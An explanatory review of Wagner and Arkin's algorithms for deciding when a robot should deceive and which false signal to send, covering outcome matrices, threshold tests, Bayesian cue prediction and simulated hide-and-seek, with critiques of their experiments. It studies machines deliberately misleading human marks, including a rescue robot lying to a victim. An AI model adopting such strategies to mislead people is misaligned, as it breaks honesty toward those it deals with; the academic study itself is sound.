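# Computational models for deciding when and how a robot should deceive

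## What it means for a robot to deceive

Robot deception is the area of robotics concerned with machines that mislead people, animals or other machines. Most of the work is about two decisions: whether misleading someone would be useful in a given situation, and what signal would mislead them. Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published an algorithm for the first decision in 2009 and one for the second in 2011. A Georgia Tech news release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, describes their work as probably the first detailed examination of the subject. Other groups have since built robots and planning programs that hide a destination, run false patrols or bluff an opponent. These systems usually mislead an adversary, a competitor or an outside observer.

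Wagner and Arkin, in *Acting Deceptively* (2011), explain most of their ideas through one example. A valuable robot works at a military base that is about to fall to attackers, who would gain information and hardware if they found it. The robot has to hide in a way that lowers the chance of anyone finding it. It might leave muddy tracks up to one hiding place and then slip into another. The robot is the deceiver, and the enemy soldier looking for it is the mark. The tracks are a false communication, meaning an act or signal that conveys something untrue. Tracks leading to the robot's actual hiding place would be a true communication and therefore not deceptive.

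### Rival definitions

Scholars do not agree on what deception is, according to *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi of experiments in which robots misled people. Wagner and Arkin took their definition from Bond and Robinson's *The evolution of deception* (1988): "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". The definition leaves out what the communicator wants or knows. Wagner and Arkin derive five steps from it. The deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it; the mark receives it and interprets it; the interpretation then influences what the mark does. Every step has to succeed for the deception to work. If a robot leaves false tracks to mislead a soldier, for example, the soldier has to see the tracks, take them for those of a robot on its way to shelter, and walk off in that direction.

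Psychologists who study lying among people require more than this. Aldert Vrij defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the deceiver considers false. In *Toward a holistic model of deception* (2020), Reid and Black, who work on security problems, similarly define it as "a deliberate attempt, without forewarning, to create in another a belief" that the communicator considers untrue, and they add the aim of changing how the receiver thinks or behaves. "Without forewarning" presumably excludes conjurors, whose audiences expect to be tricked. Masip, Garrido and Herrero tried to reconcile the field's most influential definitions, and they also defined deception as a deliberate attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

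The economists Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, emphasize belief manipulation. In their earlier working paper, *Towards a theory of deception*, deception means choosing actions "to induce erroneous inferences so as to take advantage of them". Their model also explains how a fairly sensible player can be deceived. Each player knows only how the others behave on average over a group of situations, and reasons from the simplest theory that fits that average. The average is correct, but a deceiver can take advantage of a particular case that differs from it. For example, a soldier might know correctly that robots' tracks mostly end where the robots are, but not know that this particular robot has a reason to walk differently today.

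Camouflage counts as deception under some of these definitions but not others. Wagner and Arkin's example is a grasshopper whose colour and shape match the rock and moss around it. All five of their steps occur. The insect's body produces the colouring, and a predator sees it, takes it for rock and moss, and does not attack. The grasshopper deceives under Bond and Robinson's definition. It does not deceive under Vrij's, because it attempts nothing and considers nothing untrue, or under the economists', because it never chose an action.

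Whether deception requires intent also determines who the deceiver is when a robot misleads someone. Heather Roff argued in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* that intent requires a theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or expects. If deception requires intent, a robot without that ability cannot deceive anyone, though a person can use it to deceive. Esposito and colleagues hold roughly this view. They treat the robot as an instrument and assign all the responsibility to its developers. If deception does not require intent, a very simple machine can deceive, and so can robots whose misleading signals evolved without anyone programming them.

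The obvious objection is that this definition is far too broad. Some of the scholars whom Esposito and colleagues cite already hold that any social behaviour by a robot is deceptive, including displaying an emotion or having a human-like face, because people take it for real. A category that includes a smiling reception robot, an insect and a machine faking its own trail does little to help someone decide what to regulate.

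Bond and Robinson's benefit condition excludes some false signals, such as those from a robot with a broken position beacon, because they do not tend to help the robot. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post on signalling, offers a reason for using benefit in place of intent: the post looks for an account of communication that misleads systematically, which would exclude a signal that happened to mislead the receiver once. But Roff imagines a robot butler that answers "Very nice" when its owner asks how he looks. If the answer is false and only the owner benefits, Bond and Robinson's definition does not count it as deception. Wagner (2016), in *Lies and Deception*, accepts this consequence. He classes a white lie as a lie but not a deception, camouflage as a deception but not a lie (it makes no statement), and a deceptive lie as both. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, think the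 standard definitions from biology and philosophy are inadequate and look to function instead: a state is deceptive if its function is to cause a misinformative one.

Wagner and Arkin chose a broad definition because they wanted to study deception as generally as possible. They hoped that what they learned from robots would also apply to robots dealing with people and to people dealing with each other. They objected that the economists' definition excluded the passive, unintentional cases in biology, and Wagner later wrote that it seemed to have little application beyond the economists' own investigation. That criticism is too harsh, because the robot with the muddy tracks fits the economists' definition. It picks an action to cause a wrong inference and then benefits from it. The extra breadth matters only for cases like colouring and evolved signals, which Wagner and Arkin's own algorithms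 don't handle. But the broad definition does give engineers two conditions, falsity and benefit, that a program can check without anyone having to settle whether the robot believes anything.

### Showing the false and hiding the true

The military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who were more interested in how deception works than in who is capable of it, defined it as "the distortion of perceived reality". *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adopts this definition for machines. Bell and Whaley maintained that the only two ways to deceive are simulation (showing the false) and dissimulation (hiding the true), each of which has three variants. A deceiver can show the false by mimicking somebody else, inventing an alternative reality, or decoying (drawing attention elsewhere). It can hide the true by masking (making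 the thing invisible), repackaging (disguising it), or dazzling (burying it in confusion).

In the base example, the false trail is a decoy, and staying out of sight in the real hiding place is masking. Bell and Whaley expected deceptions to combine types in this way. Tracks to every building on the base would be an example of dazzling. The grasshopper falls somewhere between masking and repackaging.

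Computer scientists have found this scheme convenient. Liu and colleagues say that their field had to widen the psychologists' definition, partly because machines have no beliefs as such and partly because work on social robots suggests that deception can also benefit the deceived. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2019) defines deception as imparting false information or hiding true information. A person watching the paper's simulated robot counts as deceived if he picks the wrong destination or is unsure which one is right. Causing doubt is therefore enough, whereas under Vrij's definition the deceiver is trying to produce a false belief.

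It is less clear whether pure hiding is a "false communication" in Bond and Robinson's sense. Wagner and Arkin treat the grasshopper's colouring as a message that only rock and moss are present. At a stretch, a robot sitting in a dark cupboard with its lights off communicates that the cupboard is empty. The question has little effect on their work, because they later assume that the deceiver sends its false communication by acting in the environment.

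### The outcome matrix

To reason about deception, a robot needs a representation of what is at stake for both sides. Wagner and Arkin use the outcome matrix, which game theorists call a normal-form game. It consists of a finite set of individuals, a non-empty set of actions for each individual, and a numerical outcome for each individual under every combination of actions. The outcome is the individual's reward minus cost. It has no units, and zero means the individual ends up neither better nor worse off.

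*Robot Deception* (2009), the earlier version of Wagner and Arkin's work, reduces the base to two hiding places and uses only two values, 18 for a good outcome and 2 for a poor one.

| | Robot hides in area 1 | Robot hides in area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier searches area 1 | robot 2, soldier 18 | robot 18, soldier 2 |
| Soldier searches area 2 | robot 18, soldier 2 | robot 2, soldier 18 |

Wagner and Arkin call this the true matrix. Suppose the robot has chosen area 1. Only the left-hand column now matters, which the robot knows but the soldier does not. The robot gets 18 if the soldier goes to area 2 and 2 if he goes to area 1. It therefore has to make searching area 1 look less rewarding than it is, searching area 2 look more rewarding, or both. Muddy tracks to area 2 do both. A soldier who believes the tracks expects 18 from area 2 and 2 from area 1, the reverse of the true payoffs. The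 matrix he now believes is called the induced matrix. He chooses area 2 because it has the higher payoff in that matrix, but he gets only 2.

If the soldier picks an area by tossing a coin, the robot's expected outcome is 10. Tracks that always mislead the soldier raise this to 18, and tracks that do so three times in four raise it to 14. If the soldier suspects a trick and reliably does the opposite of what the tracks suggest, the expected outcome falls to 2, so a failed deception can leave the robot worse off than not deceiving at all.

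### Interdependence and correspondence

The other half of the framework comes from social psychology. Interdependence theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in a 1978 book, starts from the claim that people adjust how they act towards each other according to the pattern of rewards and costs they perceive. It uses the same matrices as game theory. According to Wagner, game theorists make formal assumptions about rationality and work out each player's best strategy, whereas interdependence theorists want to understand how one person's choices affect another. They also allow for people who do not simply maximise their own reward. In their theory, a person first perceives the given matrix, then transforms it into an effective one according to temperament and feeling, and then acts. An altruist, for instance, replaces his own outcomes with his partner's. In the hiding example, the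 mark does not transform the matrix and chooses whatever he thinks will reward him most.

Interdependence theorists also place every social situation in a space of four dimensions, calculated from its matrix. Two of them matter for deception.

Interdependence, which Wagner and Arkin write as α, measures how much an agent's outcomes depend on what the other agent does. In the table it is high for the robot because, once the robot has chosen its hiding place, its outcome varies by 16 depending on where the soldier looks. If the robot were instead a burnt-out wreck with nothing worth taking, and its outcome were 10 wherever the soldier went, it would not depend on him at all and could gain nothing from a false trail.

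Correspondence, β, measures how much the two agents' outcomes rise and fall together. Wagner and Arkin give a purely cooperative situation a value of 1.0 and a purely competitive one −1.0. The table describes pure conflict, since the two outcomes in every cell add up to 20, so whatever one side gains the other loses. If the soldier were replaced by a rescue party, and both sides got 18 when the searchers looked in the right place and 2 when they did not, the conflict would disappear. Interdependence would be as high as before, but the robot would do best to leave tracks that led to its real location. Wagner and Arkin's test of whether a situation calls for deception uses only these two of the four dimensions.

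### Knowing the mark

To use these numbers, the robot needs some idea of what the soldier can do and what he wants. Wagner and Arkin store this information in a partner model, which contains features for recognising the partner again (such as hair colour, height and age), a list of the actions open to the partner, and a utility function that gives the partner's outcome for each pair of actions. The robot keeps a similar model of itself, with its own actions and utilities, and can fill in the matrix from the two models.

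Their central thesis is that a deception works only as well as the deceiver's knowledge of the mark allows. Colour-matching camouflage, for example, assumes that the mark sees colour, so it will not fool a robot that relies on infrared. They add that the deceiver need not hold this knowledge explicitly, and the grasshopper plainly does not.

A partner model is much less than a theory of mind. It covers what the soldier can do and what he gets for it. To produce an induced matrix, the robot must also predict what he will believe after seeing the tracks, which is one small part of a theory of mind. Primatologists treat deception as a possible sign of theory of mind in animals. The inference looks weaker for a robot, because its programmers may have given it only the ability to make that prediction.

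Even a robot with an excellent model of the mark must decide when to deceive and how. Wagner and Arkin grant that covert operations might call for a robot that deceives constantly, and that many other jobs call for one that never does, but they focus on robots that need to deceive occasionally. If such a robot deceives too often, people may judge it unreliable or malicious, and if it cannot deceive at all, it may not survive a conflict. When to deceive depends on the situation, which the robot can assess from the matrix. How to deceive depends on what the robot is able to do. It cannot leave false tracks on dry concrete, for example. In Wagner and Arkin's account, high interdependence and sharp conflict are therefore necessary but not sufficient for deception, because the robot must also be able to communicate something false that will lead the mark to act as the robot wants.

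## Testing whether a situation calls for deception

Wagner and Arkin presented their test for when a robot should deceive in *Robot deception* (2009). The test takes the robot's self model and partner model as input and returns true or false. True means that the situation "warrants" deception. Wagner and Arkin use the word in a strategic rather than moral sense, to mean that the robot would probably benefit from misleading its partner.

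The test has three steps:

1. The robot fills in the outcome matrix it expects to face, using the actions and utilities in the two models. An earlier algorithm of Wagner's does this, and also revises the partner model after each encounter.
2. The robot calculates where that matrix lies in interdependence space.
3. The test returns true if interdependence, α, is above a threshold k1 and correspondence, β, is below a threshold k2. Otherwise it returns false.

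The designer sets both thresholds to suit the application. A robot with a high k1 and a very negative k2 would deceive only when it depended heavily on the mark and their interests were almost completely opposed.

### Where the two conditions come from

Bond and Robinson's definition of deception has two parts, falsity and benefit, and Wagner and Arkin derive one condition from each. They derive the interdependence condition from benefit. A deception works by changing what the mark does, so the deceiver can gain only if its own outcome depends on the mark's actions.

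The conflict condition follows from the communication being false. If the robot and the soldier wanted the same thing, the robot could expect the truth to serve them both, so Wagner and Arkin conclude that a false communication implies conflict.

This inference is shakier, because it assumes that the mark will make good use of the truth. Wagner later gave the example of a robot rescuing an injured person from a disaster, where it may be unwise to be honest about the victim's chances of survival. The robot and the victim both want the victim to live, so β is high and the test returns false, yet a lie might help them both. Wagner calls a lie that benefits the hearer at the liar's expense "prosocial", and he does not count it as deception. But if the robot's task is to get the victim out alive, a calming lie benefits the robot too, so it is a deception by Bond and Robinson's definition, and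 the test still misses it. The 2011 paper lists panicking victims as a possible application and describes them as unusual cases in which a helpful robot's goals conflict with those of the person it is helping.

Wagner and Arkin call the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, because the matrix does not show whether the robot has a false signal that would work. A separate algorithm chooses the signal.

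### Calculating α and β

Kelley and Thibaut supplied the formulas for both numbers. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, turned them into a procedure that a robot could run. Their example there was a cooperative one, a person and a robot at a chemical spill who each choose between rescuing victims and cleaning up hazards. The procedure splits the variation in each agent's outcomes into three parts, each of which is a difference between two averages:

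- Own control (BC) is the change in the agent's outcome when the agent itself switches action.
- Partner control (PC) is the change when the partner switches action.
- Joint control (JC) is the change that depends on the combination, such as whether the two choices match.

An agent's interdependence is the share of this variation, measured in squares, that does not come from its own choice alone:

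α = (PC² + JC²) / (BC² + PC² + JC²)

It runs from 0 to 1. Each agent has its own α, and the test needs the deceiver's. Correspondence uses the figures for both agents, marked here R for the robot and M for the mark:

β = 2(BC_R × PC_M + PC_R × BC_M + JC_R × JC_M) / (BC_R² + PC_R² + JC_R² + BC_M² + PC_M² + JC_M²)

The product BC_R × PC_M compares how the robot's choice affects the robot with how it affects the mark. The product is positive if the choice helps both or hurts both, and negative if it helps one and hurts the other. The remaining products do the same for the mark's choice and for the combination of choices. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

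In the hiding example, the robot averages 10 in either area, so its BC is 0. It also averages 10 whichever area the soldier searches, so its PC is 0. Its outcome depends only on whether the two choices match. It gets 2 if they do and 18 if they don't, so its JC is −16. The soldier's JC is +16. The formulas give α = 1.0 and β = −1.0, the strongest possible case for deception. If a rescue party replaces the soldier, both agents have a JC of +16. Then α stays at 1.0 but β rises to 1.0, so the test returns false.

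Both numbers are ratios, which causes two problems. The first is that the test doesn't measure the size of the stakes. If the outcomes in the hiding example were 10.1 and 9.9 instead of 18 and 2, α and β would be the same, even though a perfect deception would gain the robot almost nothing.

The other concerns the scale on which the robot records the mark's outcomes. Suppose the partner model gives the soldier 180 for finding the robot and 20 for missing it, ten times the original figures. The soldier's preferences are unchanged, and the same muddy tracks would still fool him. But β moves from −1.0 to about −0.2, which is too high to pass with Wagner and Arkin's threshold. The robot therefore has to measure its own outcomes and the soldier's on a common scale, and it is hard to say what that scale would be when outcomes have no units. In the 2008 paper, Wagner and Arkin assumed that some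 method of creating accurate matrices exists, and remarked that the actual values often matter less than how one cell compares with another. That is true when an agent is picking its best action, but the result of this test depends on the actual values.

### Five familiar situations

Wagner and Arkin first checked the test against five standard situations from game theory and interdependence theory, to see whether it would pick out those in which people intuitively deceive each other. In each situation, two individuals choose whether to cooperate. The table shows what an individual receives in each case, the two coordinates, and the published verdict on whether the situation warrants deception. The 2011 version sets k1 at 0.49 and k2 at −0.33.

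| Situation | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Only this one cooperates | Neither cooperates | α | β | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No |

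They defend the verdicts with everyday examples. Teammates seldom deceive each other because it would work against their shared goal, whereas competitors do it all the time, and poker is based on it. Lending a friend money is a Trust situation, in which both people do best if both cooperate. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cite military and police situations from Robert Axelrod's work on cooperation. Their example of Chicken is negotiating a contract for a house.

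The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the coordinates are calculated. An individual averages 4 by cooperating and 8 by not cooperating, so BC is −4. It averages 10 when the other cooperates and 2 when the other does not, so PC is 8. It averages 6 whether or not the two choices match, so JC is 0. These values give α = 64/80 = 0.8. Not cooperating helps the individual but hurts the other, so β is negative, at −0.8.

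The Competitive situation passes by only 0.01, since its α is 0.5 and k1 is 0.49. In the 2009 version, k1 was 0.66, so the situation failed the test, but the table still marked it as warranting deception. The 2011 version lowers k1 just enough for the situation to pass, without explaining the change. It also still states that the Cooperative situation has an α below the threshold, which is no longer true at 0.49.

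Lowering k1 creates a bigger problem, because all five situations then satisfy the interdependence condition and β alone determines which ones call for deception. Any k2 between −0.8 and 0.2 would give the same results, and so would any k1 below 0.5, including zero. The five cases therefore support the idea that people deceive when their interests conflict, which few would dispute. They provide no evidence about interdependence, because none of them has a low α, and they give a designer little guidance on where to set the thresholds.

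Chicken is the oddest entry because it has the same coordinates as Trust but gets a "Yes/No" instead of a "No". The formulas do give 1.0 and 0.2 for both matrices, so the match is not a misprint. The matrices differ only in the sign of JC, which is 4 in Trust and −4 in Chicken. The sign disappears because α squares JC and β multiplies one individual's JC by the other's. But it affects strategy, since each individual does best by matching the other's choice in Trust and by doing the opposite in Chicken.

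The test therefore returns false for the printed Chicken matrix. Wagner and Arkin explain "Yes/No" by saying that the answer depends on how much more the risky action is worth than the safe one, which is correct for Chicken games in general. For example, if both individuals got 5 for playing safe, and one who played safe alone got 1, α would be 0.90 and β −0.36, and the test would return true. With the other payoffs as printed, however, the reward for winning would have to rise from 12 to about 135 for the test to return true.

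The test's answer of "no" also seems wrong for the printed matrix. In the traditional story behind the game, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who falsely convinces the other that his own steering has failed will get 12, because the other driver prefers swerving (4) to crashing (0). This false communication benefits the communicator even though the situation fails the test, so the conditions are not strictly necessary, at least with these thresholds.

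In the two situations that pass, the Competitive situation and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mark does better by not cooperating, whatever the deceiver does. If the mark simply maximises his own outcome, a false promise to cooperate will not change his choice. The deceiver has to make the mark misjudge his own payoffs, which is usually harder than misleading him about where a robot has gone. The induced matrix can contain any false payoffs, but the robot still needs a signal that would make the mark believe them.

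Wagner and Arkin claimed only preliminary support from this exercise. They wrote that confirming a match with human judgement would take much more psychologically valid evidence.

### The simulation

Their other experiment asked whether a robot gains anything by using the test. They generated 1,000 outcome matrices filled with random values, each with two unnamed actions for a simulated deceiver and two for a simulated mark. Each agent picked the action that maximised its own outcome. There were three conditions:

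- With no deception, both agents chose from the true matrix.
- With perfect deception, the deceiver ran the test on each matrix. If the test returned true, the deceiver created an induced matrix and the mark always chose from it, while the deceiver went on using the true one.
- With 80% successful deception, the mark chose from the induced matrix 80% of the time and from the true matrix otherwise.

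The test classified 191 of the 1,000 matrices (19.1%) as warranting deception. The deceiver's average outcome was significantly higher with either perfect or 80% successful deception than with none (p < 0.01 for both). In the other 809 matrices the deceiver behaved the same in every condition, so the whole gain came from the 191.

The 19.1% figure depends on the thresholds and on how the simulation generated its random values. Matrices from a real setting, such as a military base, are not random, so the figure does not estimate how often deception would be worthwhile in real life. Both versions of the paper report the same percentage but state different values for k1, and neither specifies which value the simulation used.

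The more serious problem is that the experiment is circular, because its design almost guaranteed the result. The rules of the simulation make the mark act on whatever matrix the deceiver invents. An agent that can decide what its opponent does will naturally get better outcomes, and with 1,000 trials even a modest advantage will be statistically significant.

Wagner and Arkin concede that the experiment may appear trivial given the definition of deception, but they offer three reasons for running it. First, nobody knew how large the benefit would be or how often a robot would have to deceive to get it. Second, nobody knew how quickly the benefit would shrink when some deceptions failed. Third, Bond and Robinson wrote their definition for living things, so someone needed to check whether artificial agents would benefit too.

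A guaranteed benefit might still be negligible, so it is reasonable to ask how large it is. The paper shows the average outcomes only as bars in a chart, and its text emphasises that the differences are significant but gives no figures for the averages. In the simulation, deceiving in about a fifth of the random situations was enough to raise the average outcome noticeably.

The simulation's rules also largely determine the effect of failure. When a deception fails, the mark chooses from the true matrix, as he would have if the deceiver had sent no signal. Failure therefore carries no penalty, and deception that works 80% of the time should bring about 80% of the gain from deception that always works. On a real base, a soldier who recognized the muddy tracks as a trick could leave the robot worse off than if it had made none.

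The simulation contains only numbers and rules for picking the larger one, with no physical robots, so it would have given the same result whatever the agents were called. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that their results, though very general, have not been shown to hold for any actual robot, person or social situation.

The choice of control also limits what the experiment can show. Wagner and Arkin compared a robot that deceives when the test's conditions are met with a robot that never deceives. This measures the value of deceiving, but the test is meant to identify when to deceive. A better comparison would have included a robot that deceives in all 1,000 situations. Under the simulation's rules, that robot would do at least as well as the one using the test, because deception carries no penalty and the mark's choice can matter to the deceiver in the other 809 matrices too. Holding back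 is only worthwhile if deceiving has a drawback. Wagner and Arkin believe it does, because frequent deception damages a robot's reputation, but they left that drawback out of the simulation.

### Costs, later encounters and human judgement

The test also leaves out the consequences of being caught. The outcome matrix has no place for them, even though each outcome is defined as reward minus cost, because the matrix lists actions such as hiding in area 1 or searching area 2, and deceiving is not one of them. The designer can make the robot more reluctant to deceive by tightening the thresholds, but the robot then becomes equally reluctant whether discovery would be harmless or disastrous.

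The test also leaves out how a deception affects later encounters. A robot that fools a guard today may meet a more suspicious guard tomorrow, or may need the same guard to believe something true. Later researchers have modelled repeated encounters, usually by building a different kind of system rather than adding a term to this one. Ayub and colleagues, for instance, tried to deceive the same people several times with a simulated robot. *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) describes a game with a fixed number of stages in which each robot has private information, such as which beachhead an evader has secretly chosen to head for. Each robot tries to minimise its expected total cost over all the stages, and it expects the others to deceive it or to counter its own deceptions. That total includes any later harm from a lie that helps at first. The paper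 also proposes a "Price of Deception" for assessing and designing such robots. With this approach, the robot has to solve a much harder problem than comparing two numbers with two thresholds.

The test assesses whether deception would benefit the robot, not whether it is permissible. The mark's losses enter the calculation only through β, where they count in favour of deception when the mark loses what the robot gains. People seem to treat such losses differently. Wagner cites an experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy in which people playing a deception game for money were sensitive to how their lies affected the other players.

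Wagner and Arkin left the moral question to others. They urged professional societies and people working on robot ethics to discuss, before such robots were in use, what rules should constrain designers. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We Need To Talk About Deception*, took up part of this discussion for social robots, including those that provide care and companionship for vulnerable people. They considered who is responsible when a deception does harm, and suggested legislation and a framework for assessing sensitive applications. Such measures would govern which robots people build and where they use them, rather than give the robot an extra condition to check.

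That condition would be difficult to write using the matrix alone. In *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, Vazquez, May and colleagues (2011) found that participants accepted lying by the robot that refereed their game more readily than lying by robots in general. People's tolerance evidently depended on which robot was lying and what it was doing, whereas α and β depend only on the pattern of payoffs, which could be the same in a party game and a fraud.

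The test has yet to be compared with human judgement. In 2011 Wagner and Arkin called for experiments to measure how well the situations it selects match those that a random sample of people would select. Wagner later made this kind of comparison for a related test, which uses outcome matrices to decide whether a situation demands trust. *Towards Robots that Trust* (Wagner and Robinette, 2015) gives the example of an investor who can keep 10 or hand it to someone who will triple it. The investor gets 15 if that person splits the money evenly and nothing if that person keeps it all. Investing demands trust because its result depends heavily on the other person, the result of keeping the money does not, and the investor prefers honoured trust (15) to no trust (10) and no trust to broken trust (0).

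Wagner and Robinette asked people to judge whether written stories, and in a second experiment mazes, required trust. The test's predictions correlated with these judgements at 0.592 for the stories and 0.406 for the mazes, which Wagner and Robinette call strong for a study of human subjects. The predictions account for about 35% of the variation in the judgements of the stories and 16% for the mazes. So a test based on outcome matrices can capture part of what people mean by a social concept, but misses a good deal. The result does not transfer directly to deception, where the conditions are different. But the trust test also has numerical thresholds, which Wagner and Robinette expect to vary from person to person, with more cautious people seeing a need for trust at lower levels of risk. If the same is true of deception, no single k1 and k2 will match everybody's judgement.

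## Choosing a false trail in robot hide-and-seek

When the test returns true, the robot still has to choose a false signal. Wagner and Arkin's 2011 "acting deceptively" algorithm makes this choice using the partner model, the true matrix, a list of false signals that the robot can produce, and two numbers that set how far to distort the mark's view of the payoffs. The robot has to finish signalling before the mark acts, because muddy tracks are useless once the soldier has chosen where to search.

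### The algorithm

The algorithm has six steps:

1. The robot runs the preliminary test and stops if the situation does not warrant deception.
2. It finds the mark's action that would leave the robot worst off. In hide-and-seek, that action is searching the place where the robot is hiding.
3. It builds the induced matrix, the one it wants the mark to believe. To do this it subtracts d1 from the mark's payoff for the harmful action and adds d2 to the mark's payoff for every other action.
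4. For each signal on its list, it predicts how the signal would change the mark's expectations and what matrix the mark would then believe.
5. It picks the signal whose predicted matrix comes closest to the induced matrix.
6. It sends the signal and takes whichever of its own actions is best in the true matrix. The mark forms its own view of the payoffs, which may differ from the robot's prediction, and acts on it.

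Wagner and Arkin use k1 and k2 for both the two shifts and the thresholds in the preliminary test. Writing the shifts as d1 and d2 avoids confusing them with the thresholds.

The worked example has two corridors. If the mark finds the robot, the mark gets 10 and the robot gets −10, and these values are reversed if the mark misses it. The robot hides in the left corridor, and both shifts are 20.

| Mark's action | True payoff to robot | True payoff to mark | Shift | Payoff the mark should expect |
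|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search left | −10 | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Search right | 10 | −10 | +20 | 10 |

The shifts exactly reverse the mark's payoffs. A mark that believed the induced matrix would search the right-hand corridor, and the robot would get 10. Smaller shifts would also work if they added up to more than 20, the gap between the mark's two true payoffs. With shifts of 10 each, both corridors would look worth 0, so the mark would have no reason to prefer either.

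Shifts can also be too large. If finding the robot is worth 10, no trail can convince a soldier that a corridor is worth 30. Wagner and Arkin note that the available signals limit how large the shifts can usefully be. They suggest the robot could derive the values from experience of similar situations, from its own motivations or from the true matrix, but give no method.

The third step has a weakness that does not appear in the two-corridor example. It lowers the payoff of the worst action and raises all the others by the same amount, even if some of them are also bad for the robot. Suppose there is a third corridor in the centre, where a searching soldier would usually hear the robot next door. The algorithm would make the centre look as attractive as the right-hand corridor, although the robot should strongly prefer to send the soldier to the right.

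The robot could avoid this problem by skipping the induced matrix. It would predict what the mark would do after each signal, look up its own outcome in the true matrix, and send the signal with the best result. Wagner and Arkin come close to this rule, since a comment in their algorithm describes the chosen signal as the one "resulting in maximum outcome". The simpler rule could also subtract a penalty for the resources each signal uses, such as the time it takes to lay a false trail, which the matching step has no way to include.

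### Predicting what the mark will conclude

The fourth step is the difficult one. Wagner and Arkin say that how a piece of information will affect another individual's beliefs is an open question, and arguably the hardest part of deception between people as well. Predicting this effect can also lead to an endless regress, in which the deceiver knows that the trail is fake, the mark knows that the deceiver knows, and so on. Their robot stops at the first level and assumes that the mark will think the trail is real.

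The robot makes the prediction with a Bayesian network, a set of variables connected by arrows from causes to effects, with probabilities attached. One variable is the robot's location, which the mark cannot see. The other three are cues the mark might detect: a heat signature, a sound and visible tracks. Each variable can take the value left, centre or right. The arrows run from the location to the cues, because a robot in the left corridor causes heat, noise and tracks there. Wagner and Arkin assume that both the deceiver and the mark understand this.

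The robot enters the cues it might fake and calculates how likely each corridor would then look. In the published example, all three cues point right, and the network gives a probability of 0.931 for the right corridor and 0.0345 for each of the others.

Those figures fit a network in which the three corridors start out equally likely and each cue is three times as likely to appear at the robot's true location as at either of the other two. Three cues pointing to the same corridor then favour it over each alternative by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1. That gives it a probability of 27/29, or 0.931, and each of the others 1/29, or 0.0345. On the same assumptions, one cue would give that corridor a probability of 0.6, and two would give it 0.82.

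Strictly, these are probabilities of where the robot is, but Wagner and Arkin also treat them as predictions of where the mark will search. This makes little difference if the mark trusts every cue, because it will then search where the robot seems most likely to be. But a suspicious mark could see three cues pointing right and search elsewhere because of them.

The robot then multiplies the mark's payoffs by the probabilities. The payoff for finding the robot on the right falls from 10 to 9.3, and the payoff for finding it on the left becomes 0.3. The result is the matrix that the robot expects the mark to believe after the signal.

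Wagner and Arkin first compared this matrix with the induced one using Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding cells. They found that this gave every cell equal weight, whether or not the cell affected the mark's choice. They then averaged the mark's payoffs for each search action over the robot's possible locations and measured the distance between the two matrices' averages.

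The second measure makes sense because the predicted payoffs already include the probabilities. With all three cues pointing right, the predicted payoffs for searching right add up to about 8.6, which is the mark's expected gain from searching there. The payoffs for searching left or centre add up to about −9.3 each. The averages are a third of these figures, so they rank the corridors in the mark's order of preference.

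Because this game is so symmetrical, the result of the calculation is always that the robot should point to any corridor except the true one. If the robot is on the left, a signal pointing to the centre matches the induced matrix exactly as well as an equally strong signal pointing right. The size of the shifts doesn't affect this, as long as they are large enough to change the mark's mind. The algorithm's choice between heat, sound and tracks is less obvious, because the best cue depends on what the mark can sense.

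### The simulated game

Wagner and Arkin tested that choice in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. They describe the game as a variation on foraging, a well-studied problem in which a robot searches for objects. In hide-and-seek, the robot searches for another agent, which succeeds only if the searcher fails. They ran the simulation in MissionLab, a software package for designing robot missions.

The hider and the seeker started from the same place. The hider picked one of three corridors at random, chose a false signal and a corridor for it to point to, and hid. The seeker then searched one corridor. The deception succeeded if the seeker did not find the hider.

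There were eight types of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision, including a type with no sensors. A seeker needed infrared to detect a false heat signature, hearing to detect a false sound, and vision to detect false tracks. The hider did not know which type it faced, but it could ask up to three yes-or-no questions, one about each sensor, in random order. The seeker always answered truthfully. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that a more realistic hider might have to look at its opponent and spot a camera or a microphone, but they considered this far beyond the scope of the work.

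The deception succeeded 78% of the time when the hider asked no questions and 95% when it asked all three, a significant difference (p < 0.01). Wagner and Arkin conclude that knowing more about the mark helps a robot deceive it.

Wagner and Arkin state that they conducted thirty runs for each number of questions, but these percentages must come from more runs. In thirty runs, 23 successes would be 77% and 24 would be 80%, so 78% is impossible, and so is 95%. The confidence intervals are also too narrow for thirty runs, which would usually give 95% intervals of about ±15 points around 78% and ±8 around 95%. The published intervals are ±5 and ±3, which are what 240 runs would give. The significance level also suggests more runs, because with thirty per condition the difference would have a p-value of about 0.05. Wagner and Arkin most likely conducted thirty runs for each of the eight seeker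 types, or 240 for each number of questions.

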